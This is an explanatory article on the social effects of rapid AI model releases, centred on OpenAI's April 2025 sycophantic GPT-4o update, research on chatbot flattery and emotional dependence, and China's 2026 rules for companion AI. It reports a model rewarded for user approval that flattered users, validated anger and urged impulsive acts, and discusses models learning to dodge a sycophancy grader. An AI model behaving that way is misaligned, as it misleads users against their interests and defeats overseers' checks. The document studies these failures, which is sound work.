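# Unintended social effects of rapid AI releases, and how regulators try to foresee and monitor them

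## What rapid iteration, unintended effects and systemic risk mean

Rapid iteration in artificial intelligence (AI) is the practice of releasing new or revised models in quick succession, each shaped by how people used the last. A model is the trained program at the core of an AI product, and one product may run on many models in turn. ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI launched in 2022, has kept its name while its models have changed. More than a billion people now use products of this kind. New releases affect these users, and people who have never opened a chatbot, in ways the makers did not intend. Some of these effects are welcome, but governments worry about the harmful ones, and most of all about those that could spread through a society before anyone has measured them.

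The unintended social effects of AI are hard to regulate largely because a company can revise a model in weeks, while researchers may need months or years to find out whether it has changed how people work, learn or look after one another. Regulators in the European Union, China, the United Kingdom and the United States have adopted or proposed rules for anticipating such effects and monitoring them after release.

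### How companies revise a model

Work on a new model usually starts from a base model, which engineers make by training a large neural network, a program with very many adjustable numbers, to predict the next piece of text, image or sound in an enormous collection of data. Google pretrained its Gemini 3.1 Pro model on material scraped from the web, licensed works, data from its users and synthetic (computer-generated) data, according to *Gemini Takes the Lead*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

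A base model can continue a text fluently but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further. People write sample answers or rank the model's own, and a method called reinforcement learning adjusts the model towards answers that score highly. Google used reinforcement learning to train Gemini 3.1 Pro in multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and mathematical proof. This stage of training also determines much of a chatbot's manner, such as its warmth and how readily it agrees with users.

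Developers then test the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and try to provoke it into harmful output. They may also run an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others the old one, and compare the responses. If the results satisfy the company, it releases the model, often by swapping it into a product that people already use. In November 2026, for example, Google replaced Gemini 4 Argon with Gemini 4 Neon in its Gemini app, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*.

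Developers build the next version using ratings, complaints, conversation logs and data on how often users return to the new one. Google described Gemini 3.6 Flash, a cheaper and faster model from July 2026, as built on feedback from customers and developers, according to Constellation Research's *Google launches new Gemini model trio, teases Gemini 4* (2026).

Companies can release revisions in quick succession partly because they can train the same base model further instead of starting over each time. Only feedback that arrives quickly, such as a thumbs-up, can shape the next version. A change in somebody's friendships, or in the number of trainees an employer takes on, may show only several versions later, and the company may never hear of it. Without other checks, this cycle improves a model on whatever the company can measure quickly. The best-known example of what can result is the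 ChatGPT update of April 2025, which made the chatbot flatter its users.

### Three speeds

When people say that AI is moving fast, they may mean that companies release models often, that the models' abilities are growing quickly, or that the public is adopting the products quickly. The distinction matters because a rule that slows one of these may not affect the others.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026. It was the laboratory's fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models. 9to5Google, a news site, reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had earlier spoken of releasing the smaller Flash models "almost at a monthly cadence". At the autumn's rate, Google would release about fifteen models during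 a study that followed users for six months.

Yet Neon was hardly more able than the model before it, Gemini 4 Carbon. It scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines the results of many tests, against Carbon's 60. Cost and time changed more, falling from $7.76 to $6.44 per task and from about 36 minutes to about 21. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported that in early September Google's best model ranked only tenth on the same index, despite all those releases. By November Google had climbed to third, so frequent releases can accompany large gains, but how often a company releases models is a poor measure of how much they improve. A model that is only cheaper and faster may still matter a good deal to society, since people will hand it more of their work.

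The most detailed recent evidence on the growth of AI abilities concerns Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, reviewing internal performance data, computing budgets and staff surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025 and the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

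The estimate depends on the method. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses of the benchmarks, and 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. METR tentatively credited about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research. Outsiders cannot check all the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top.

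Some of that growth happened out of public view. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that the underlying pace had not changed, apart from a single jump, but this argument fails once Anthropic's internal models are included. So abilities can grow without a release, and a new release may add little to them. Everyday wording makes this difference easy to miss. The news agency AP (2026), for example, described Anthropic as "developing" its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, which a reader might take to mean twice as many products.

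Adoption is the third speed. In November 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said 100 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (29 September 2026) put the company's "collective" weekly audience at 1.2 billion. The comparison is rough because the later total may include other products, but a twelvefold rise in under three years means a doubling about every ten months.

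Each speed creates a different problem for people studying social effects. Frequent releases leave less time to study each model before it is replaced. Growing abilities make possible uses that researchers have no earlier experience with. Fast adoption shortens the time between the first sign of an effect and its spread to a large part of the population, even if the model never changes.

### Effects that nobody aimed at

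The American sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account of why deliberate action has results that the actor did not expect in a 1936 essay, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*. One of his five causes is ignorance, because people have to act before they know everything relevant, and finding out more takes time they need for other things. Another is error, which often comes from assuming out of habit that a method that worked before will work in new circumstances. A third, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest", is wanting the immediate result so much that one does not consider other results.

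Basic values can also keep people from considering consequences, if they hold that an action is right whatever follows from it. Merton's example was the Protestant ethic of hard work and thrift, whose followers grew wealthy and so became less austere. Finally, a public prediction can change the behaviour it describes. Merton argued that Marx's forecast of deepening misery among workers helped to spur the labour organising that made it less true.

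Most of these causes apply readily to software. A team makes an error of habit when it relies on the tests that caught the last model's faults. If managers judge the team on weekly usage, it also has an immediate interest in raising usage. The fifth cause makes it hard to judge how accurate warnings were, since a warning that leads people to take care will afterwards look like a false alarm.

Merton wrote of "unanticipated" consequences, whereas most people now say "unintended", and the two words differ in meaning. An effect is unintended if the makers of a system did not aim at it. They may have foreseen it and accepted it, as a factory owner accepts smoke. They may have missed something that a simple test, or a conversation with a nurse or a teacher, would have revealed. Or the effect may have been unforeseeable, meaning that no reasonable inquiry before the release would have revealed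 it. Calling an effect unintended therefore does not in itself excuse the makers. Better work before a release can help only with effects that somebody could have foreseen.

It is often hard to tell afterwards which kind of effect occurred, because hindsight makes most things look predictable. Merton added that it is difficult to establish how far an action caused a result, and that people revise their account of their intentions to fit what happened.

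The British scholar David Collingridge observed in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people cannot easily predict how a technology will affect society until it is well developed and widely used. By then, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This problem is called the Collingridge dilemma.

One reply is the precautionary principle. The strict version, as defined by its critic Adam Thierer, an American policy researcher, is that society should not embrace an innovation until its developers can prove that it will cause no harm. Hardly any general-purpose product could meet that standard. The Rio Declaration of 1992, an international statement on the environment, contains a much milder version: when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective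 protection.

Collingridge himself recommended "intelligent trial and error", which means moving in small steps, keeping designs flexible and decisions decentralised, and limiting the harm from mistakes so that people can learn from them. AI companies make a similar case for iterative deployment, the policy of releasing successive systems early so that developers and society can learn from their use. This only partly matches Collingridge's approach. Software is easy to change, as he wanted designs to be, but a new default for hundreds of millions of people is not a small step, and he wanted innovation to keep to the pace at which people learn. A fortnight may be enough to learn whether users like a model, but it is too short to learn much about how the model affects them.

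A related idea is the pacing problem, the tendency of law to lag behind technology. Larry Downes's *The Laws of Disruption* (2009) argues that technology changes exponentially, while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. This seems different from the Collingridge dilemma, although Thierer regards the two as more or less the same problem. A faster legislature would ease the pacing problem, which comes from slow institutions. The Collingridge dilemma would remain, because even a parliament that could pass a law overnight would not know, in the first months of a new technology, which law to pass.

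### When a local effect becomes systemic

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where it refers to the possible collapse of an entire financial system or market. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) applies the term to AI, calling a risk systemic if the consequences of a misbehaving system could reach a large part of a society and harm its values, assets or goods. More generally, systemic risk is the risk of harm that spreads through, or builds up across, a whole society, market or institution, though European Union law defines it more narrowly. A severe harm is not necessarily systemic. If a chatbot gives one person fatal advice, the harm is systemic only if it can spread or accumulate.

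Such harm may be sudden or slow. Darius and colleagues give the examples of an error in an AI-run electricity grid that blacks out a country, and the gradual polarisation that they attribute to social media. Slow harm is harder for regulators to deal with because, unlike a blackout, it can be disputed. Researchers still argue over how much polarisation social media has caused.

Darius and colleagues also stress that good behaviour in each part of a system does not guarantee a good result for the whole. Bank runs show why. A depositor who takes money out of a shaky bank is acting sensibly, and if enough depositors do so the bank fails. It follows that a developer could test a model thoroughly on its own, find nothing wrong, and still miss the harm. A local effect can become systemic by at least five routes:

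- A single default setting reaches everyone, so that a small flaw in a model's manner or judgement turns up in hundreds of millions of conversations at once.
- Users adapt to a system, arranging their habits or feelings around it, so that withdrawing or reversing it also hurts them.
- The system produces output faster than the people who must check it can cope with, and errors or a backlog build up behind them.
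- Individual choices that are each sensible add up to a total that nobody would have chosen, as in the bank run.
- Many people, firms or AI agents (systems that carry out series of actions with little human direction) rely on the same model or copy one another, so that they all go wrong together.

None of these strictly requires rapid iteration, since a single model left unchanged for ten years could do harm through all five. The added effect of rapid releases has to be worked out case by case, and in some cases the speed of adoption or the growth of abilities may account for more of the harm.

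### Looking ahead and keeping watch

Anticipation means trying to identify the possible effects of a release before it happens. It includes risk assessments, forecasts and social experiments, in which researchers try a system out on a limited group and study what happens. Post-market monitoring means gathering information about a system's behaviour and effects once it is in use, for example through incident reports, surveys and usage data.

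In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) argues that regulators should put much more effort into monitoring than into foresight. Many AI rules sort systems into risk classes in advance and set duties to match. Paz objects that this treats risk as a fixed property of a system, when harm often arises late, from the way users, companies and institutions adapt to the system and to the rules. For instance, a firm may redesign its product to fall just outside a risk class, so that compliance appears to improve while the harm moves somewhere less visible. By the time the harm is obvious, people may depend on the product too much to undo the change. Paz recommends that regulators map how these groups influence one another, simulate a policy before adopting it, and keep revising it as evidence comes in.

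This argument comes from the theory of complex systems, and it proves less than Paz suggests. Plenty of harms are predictable enough to list beforehand, and sorting systems by risk at least helps a small agency decide where to look first. Paz's own simulations would be a form of anticipation. Monitoring also requires anticipation, because somebody has to decide in advance what to count and measure it before the release. Otherwise there will be nothing to compare the later figures with.

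It is getting harder to foresee a model's effects by testing it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update from 20 November, find that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. If evaluators are less sure what a model can do, their forecasts of how people will use it are less reliable, and more depends on monitoring after release.

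## The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and finished the next day. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them at the expense of the truth or their own interests. OpenAI withdrew it within days and published two accounts of what went wrong. The software developer Willison (2025) found the first thin, but compared the second to a good post-mortem that engineers write after an outage.

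Users complained right away. One mockingly asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it answered that the idea "has potential". *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) recounts this exchange in a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. More seriously, the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the second of the two accounts.

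Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI's engineers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. This quickly softened the behaviour. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The faulty model had been in use for roughly five days. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, put the number of people using ChatGPT each week at 500 million. OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle, so it had not announced it in advance and had explained little in the release notes.

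### How approval came to outweigh candour

In the year after it launched GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. For each update, engineers separately tested many smaller adjustments to the training process, then combined them into one model and evaluated it.

During reinforcement learning, each answer's score combined several reward signals. One signal might reward correct answers, another safe ones, and another those that users like. Engineers set the weight of each signal, and changing the weights can alter a model's behaviour even if the signals stay the same.

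For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath ChatGPT's answers. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. The update also changed the chatbot's memory and added more recent data. OpenAI concluded that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

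An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up in this way. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a plan to put all their savings into a friend's restaurant. A candid answer explains the risk, while a flattering one praises the user's courage. The main signal, which rewards accuracy and usefulness, scores the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5. The signal based on user ratings scores them 0.4 and 0.9, respectively. Each answer's total score is a weighted average of the two signals.

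| Weight on main signal | Weight on user ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.64 | 0.66 |

Training starts with the weights in the top row. Two teams then each propose a change that cuts the main signal's weight by ten percentage points. With either change alone (middle row), the candid answer still scores higher, so both teams report no problem. With both changes (bottom row), the flattering answer scores higher, and training over many prompts would push the model towards flattery.

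The real weights may have been quite different. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". The employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries said more directly that the company had given too much weight to the exchanges that users liked. Both accounts come from inside OpenAI, but they agree, and later experiments support the claim that people rate flattering answers more highly.

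### Why the checks did not stop it

OpenAI evaluated the update in four ways before releasing it. The first was a set of offline tests of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results were mostly good. None of these tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec, its published guidance on how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

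The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned the harm a malicious user might do with the model's help. A sycophantic model instead harms well-meaning users by agreeing with them when it should not. OpenAI did test how its models answered questions about suicide and health. It used its tests for made-up facts and deception mainly to track progress.

OpenAI then ran an A/B test with a small number of users, comparing their ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Four employees told the New York Times that the version that became the April update, known internally as HH, stood out among several candidates because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily. This was weak evidence that the model was good for them. OpenAI had trained it partly on users' thumbs-up ratings and was now judging it partly by the same kind of rating, so a model that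 had learned to flatter users would score well.

Only the expert testers suspected a problem. These employees talked to each new model to judge whether it behaved as it should, a step the company called a "vibe check", and some felt that this model was slightly off. OpenAI maintains that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. However, three employees told the newspaper that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up an internal chat channel before the release to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, some OpenAI staff had foreseen the effect, though the company did not intend it.

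The company trusted its good metrics over the unease of a few specialist testers, a decision it later called wrong. Willison considered this the biggest mistake in the affair. It does look more serious than the missing test, since no company can test for everything and the testers' job was to catch what the other checks missed.

### What sycophantic answers do to people

OpenAI withdrew the update before outside researchers could run a proper experiment on it, so the evidence on harm comes from later studies of sycophantic chatbots in general.

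*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, published in Science in March 2026, is the most detailed study of personal advice. It found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. It also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be at fault, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. One poster had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. According to the news site The Decoder, GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable", while the most popular human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home.

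In the most realistic of the three experiments, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. Half talked to a version that endorsed what they had done, about as readily as commercial models do, and half to one that disapproved. The first group were more convinced than the second that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. Their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship was about half a point, or roughly 10%, lower. In the other two experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in a quarrel, it was 28% and 21% lower.

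These judgements did not differ significantly between warm and neutral answers, or between answers that participants believed a person had written and those they believed a machine had written. Making a chatbot less gushing would therefore not solve the problem if it still endorsed the same conduct. Participants also rated the sycophantic answers 9 to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would come back, which helps to explain why HH did so well in its A/B test.

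The study has limits, some of which Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. All the participants were in the United States, and the main results concern what people said they would do after a single exchange. More importantly, every participant received advice that either endorsed or condemned their behaviour. The experiments therefore show that a flattering adviser leaves people less willing to make amends than a critical one does, but not whether people would have been better off with no chatbot.

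In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the economists Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) did include a group without a chatbot, and their results are more reassuring. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or first talked for about three minutes with an ordinary chatbot or a deliberately more sycophantic one. If flattery entrenches people, those who lean in opposite directions should end up further apart after the chat.

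Users' views ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after they talked to the ordinary chatbot. This chatbot was still plainly sycophantic, as 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's initial leaning. The remaining 38% and the facts it supplied seem to have been enough to change some minds. The chat also made people slightly more accurate on questions with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the gap to widen.

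The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. Conlon and Schwardmann also found that the more sycophantic chatbot brought people together less than the ordinary one did, though it did not drive them further apart than having no chat. The extra flattery therefore reduced the benefit of advice. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), an experiment with novices solving problems, similarly found that a less sycophantic chatbot corrected more of their mistaken beliefs. But choosing an investment differs greatly from deciding whether to apologise to a sister, and three minutes of chat cannot show how months of daily agreement affect someone.

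Researchers disagree more sharply about what users want. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred the sycophantic model and concluded that market forces alone were unlikely to correct the problem. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Perhaps most people like some flattery but dislike a lot of it. The April update provided evidence for both sides, since users in the A/B test preferred the new version but many others ridiculed it as soon as it came out.

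A drop of a tenth in people's willingness to make amends is small in any one quarrel. It could become a risk to society because a chatbot's default setting affects many quarrels at once, and because the other person never chose to consult a chatbot. Cheng and colleagues describe this as a systemic risk to users' judgement. This is so far extrapolated from experiments, and confirming it would take long-term studies of friendships and families.

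### What OpenAI has changed since

In its first account, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let them choose among several default personalities. In its second, it said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as grounds for blocking a release even when the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give expert testers more say and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

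Fortune (2025) reported that outside experts doubted small adjustments would be enough and thought a full solution would require more substantial changes to how companies develop and train models. OpenAI changed its training for GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025. It scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal, in effect adding a counterweight to users' approval. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives scores on a sycophancy test, where lower is better, of 0.145 for the most recent version of GPT-4o, 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model and 0.040 for the slower "thinking" model. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among people on the free service and 75% less common among subscribers.

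Those are large improvements, but OpenAI both trained the model to score well on sycophancy and measured the results. A model trained this way may learn to avoid flattery that the grader detects while still agreeing too readily in ways that the grader misses. An independent test would be more convincing.

Some users found GPT-5 cold, and OpenAI soon made it "warmer and friendlier". This time it announced the change, called it subtle and said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. A developer quoted the announcement in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, and complained that "Great question!" was starting to appear in answers. The company had at least kept its promises to test for sycophancy and to announce small updates. In October 2025 it also introduced tests for emotional reliance, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*.

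Commercial pressure continued. That same month, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

OpenAI has since developed two broader methods for finding faults. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes one, which uses AI models to find past conversations in which the user's mood worsened and to work out whether ChatGPT was the cause. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain breaches of the Model Spec. However, the method seems poorly suited to finding sycophancy, because flattered users usually leave in a good mood.

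The other method comes closer to what the company lacked in April 2025. Before a release, OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last answer and has the new model write a replacement, then counts how often the new model misbehaves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covers about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of bad behaviour. The predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst errors were around ten times as large. OpenAI does not mention sycophancy among the 20, though the method should suit a fault that is common in ordinary chats. Its main weakness for detecting sycophancy is that it tests only one answer in each conversation, whereas flattery can build up over a long exchange.

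Sycophancy remains common across the industry. Anthropic found it in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found that the average model was about as sycophantic as the ordinary chatbot in their experiment. They saw no sign that newer models were more sycophantic. These figures are not comparable with OpenAI's scores because each team defines and counts sycophancy differently.

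### Speed as the cause and as the remedy

Haste may explain part of the episode. OpenAI was updating the model about every ten weeks and merging many changes at a time, and its tests for sycophancy were still in development when it released HH. The short cycle also favoured quick feedback. In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

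Delay alone would probably not have helped, though, because another month of the same A/B test would have produced more favorable results. The company needed a test that at least one competitor already had, and a rule that let its expert testers stop a release. Neither required slowing every later update, only a willingness to hold this one back until someone had looked into the testers' concerns.

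Sudden changes may carry a risk of their own. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people who are used to a chatbot's flattery learn to discount it, and are misled only when it exceeds what they expect. In their experiment, people who used AI at least weekly were drawn further from their first leanings than less frequent users were. If that explanation is right, an unannounced update that suddenly makes a chatbot more flattering will mislead even experienced users, at least until they adjust.

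Rapid iteration also let OpenAI replace a faulty model for hundreds of millions of people in about 24 hours. Few other industries could recall a product so fast. But the version it restored, from late March and known internally as GG, was also too flattering. Sam Altman, the chief executive, acknowledged at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot sycophantic. In March, before HH existed, he had received puzzling emails from users who believed that ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Each update changed both the model's personality and its abilities, so the company could not easily undo one without the other.

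OpenAI took only days to fix the flattery that was crude enough for users to mock, but it did not markedly reduce the milder kind, which many of them enjoyed, until GPT-5 became the default model 100 days after the rollback ended. That spring and summer, some people talked to ChatGPT for hours a day. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of mental health crises during conversations with it, though such a collection cannot show how far the chatbot caused them. Some users had also grown attached to GPT-4o, which made its later withdrawal painful. No outside body could require a faster fix. The European Union's duties for makers of general-purpose models, for example, did not apply until August 2025.

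## Emotional dependence on chatbots and China's 2026 rules

Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot for comfort or company so much that it harms the user or makes losing the chatbot distressing. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, which offer artificial friends and partners, were always likely to produce it. The risk was less obvious with ChatGPT, which OpenAI built as a general assistant. But in its second account of the sycophantic update of April 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen less of a year earlier.

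The product had also become easier to confide in. Users could hold spoken conversations with ChatGPT from September 2023, and from April 2025 it could draw on all their past chats. Memory matters to people who want company. *“擦边”，一夜终结* (2026), a report in the magazine 中国新闻周刊 (China Newsweek), describes a Chinese user, Li Ziyi, who mentioned to a chatbot that she loved crayfish. A week later she asked it what to have for lunch, and it suggested crayfish. She told the magazine she doubted that a person would have remembered. Other users have nobody else to turn to. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) describes Song Wenxin, a designer who moved to Chengdu for her first job and knew no one her own age there. She wanted someone experienced who would put up with her, and AI met that need.

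Such conversations are a small part of what people do with assistants. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and outside economists, classed 1.9% of messages as being about relationships and personal reflection. But when hundreds of millions of people use a chatbot, even a rare use can involve many of them.

### Trials and surveys

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies in March 2025. In the first, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, neutral voice or more expressive voice) with a type of conversation (personal, impersonal or open-ended). They then measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

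The assigned conditions made only modest differences. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those with open-ended ones, but tended to be less dependent on the chatbot. Time spent was a clearer warning sign. Regardless of group, participants who used ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent at the end, and to socialise less. But they chose how long to spend beyond the required minimum, so lonely people may have talked to it for longer. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

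In the companion study, Phang and colleagues used software to look for emotional cues in more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. Most conversations contained few cues, and a small number of heavy users accounted for a disproportionate share of them. An average across all users would therefore hide most of the problem.

A larger trial, which Kirk and colleagues published in December 2025, gives better evidence about cause. The researchers adjusted a model's internal activity so that it sought a relationship with the user more or less strongly, then randomly assigned about 3,500 people to different settings. Over four weeks, users found the relationship-seeking versions less enjoyable to talk to, yet grew more attached to them and more inclined to seek AI company in future. Attachment was strongest at moderate settings, so a regulator who looked only for very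 affectionate chatbots would miss the ones that create the most attachment. A month of use brought no measurable benefit to users' psychological or social health, though this does not show that the chatbots caused harm.

Population surveys cover far more people but provide weaker evidence about cause. Perlis and colleagues, in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (2026), analysed a survey of nearly 21,000 people, about a tenth of whom used AI daily. Daily users had roughly 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. Depression might lead people to chatbots, chatbots might deepen depression, or something else, such as losing a job, might lead to both.

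Some studies have also found benefits. A June 2026 study in the medical journal JAMA found that nearly one in five American adolescents and young adults had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and that 91.7% of those who had found it helpful, according to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*. Other research cited in the article found that even brief exchanges can ease loneliness, especially among isolated older people. However, people who feel better after a chat may still become dependent on chatbots.

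### What OpenAI's percentages mean

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that, in a given week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that about 0.15% seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. The product had some 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people.

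These figures do not show that ChatGPT caused the distress. In US surveys, about one adult in twenty reports having seriously considered suicide in the past year, so any service with 800 million users will have many who are in crisis. Some of them will have turned to the chatbot for that reason. To estimate its effect, researchers would need to know how similar people fared without it, or with a different version.

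Rare conditions are also hard to count. If a detector wrongly flags one in a thousand untroubled users and flags 0.15% of all users in total, about two-thirds of its flags will be false alarms. It will also miss people who hide their feelings. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations were hard to detect and measure, and that its estimates might change. The estimates are most useful for planning, because they indicate how many people a badly designed response could reach in a week.

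### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's model menu without warning. Many users were furious, and some grieved. In a public question-and-answer session the next day, one told Sam Altman that GPT-5 was wearing the skin of a dead friend. Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, and OpenAI did so within days, but users of the free service did not get it back. Altman later said it had been a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that people relied on.

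In *“Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human”*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 social media posts from the campaign to save GPT-4o. Some users had built the model into their work, while others thought of it as a companion that no other model could replace. Lai also found that denying users a choice helped turn private complaints into a collective protest about their rights. This suggests that OpenAI could have reduced some of the distress by withdrawing the model differently.

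The second withdrawal was more orderly. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and it kept to that date. People who had a romantic relationship with the model therefore lost it the day before Valentine's Day. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That was a sound commercial reason to retire it, but the figure doesn't measure how attached those users were, and they probably included many of the most attached.

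Keeping GPT-4o indefinitely would also have had drawbacks. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, had used the model for months before his suicide, and his family says the chatbot played a part in his death. Once people depend on a product, a company may cause harm whether it keeps the product or removes it. Companies that release models rapidly face this dilemma more often, because each new model replaces one that somebody has got used to.

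### China's Interim Measures

China has gone furthest in regulating dependence itself. On 10 April 2026 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and four other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Administration of AI Anthropomorphic Interactive Services. The measures, which cover AI services that imitate human beings, took effect on 15 July.

Apps for socialising with AI already had 70.3 million active users in China in November 2025, according to data company QuestMobile, cited in Caixin Global's *China proposes limits on AI companion apps to curb addiction* (2025). Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reported that in a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors, over 20% agreed that they only wanted to chat with AI and not with real people. A single survey cannot show whether AI had made them less sociable. *China Is Worried About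 AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) adds that China has long restricted minors' video gaming, and that its policy circles often discuss American lawsuits over suicides linked to chatbots.

The Measures cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to offer the Chinese public continuous emotional interaction. Tools for customer service, work assistance, teaching and research are exempt unless they involve such interaction. *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, says the rules are unlikely to apply to providers based abroad.

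Providers must not aim to replace users' social lives, control their psychology or make them dependent. Nor may they cater to users excessively, a ban that seems to cover sycophancy. The required response depends on what the provider notices, according to the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services*:

- If a user shows signs of overdependence, a pop-up or similar notice must remind them that they are talking to AI.
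- After more than two hours of continuous use, the service must remind any user to watch the time.
- If a user shows extreme emotions, the chatbot must respond soothingly and encourage them to seek help.
- If a user clearly expresses an intention to attempt suicide or self-harm, or faces a major financial loss, the provider must step in with help and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

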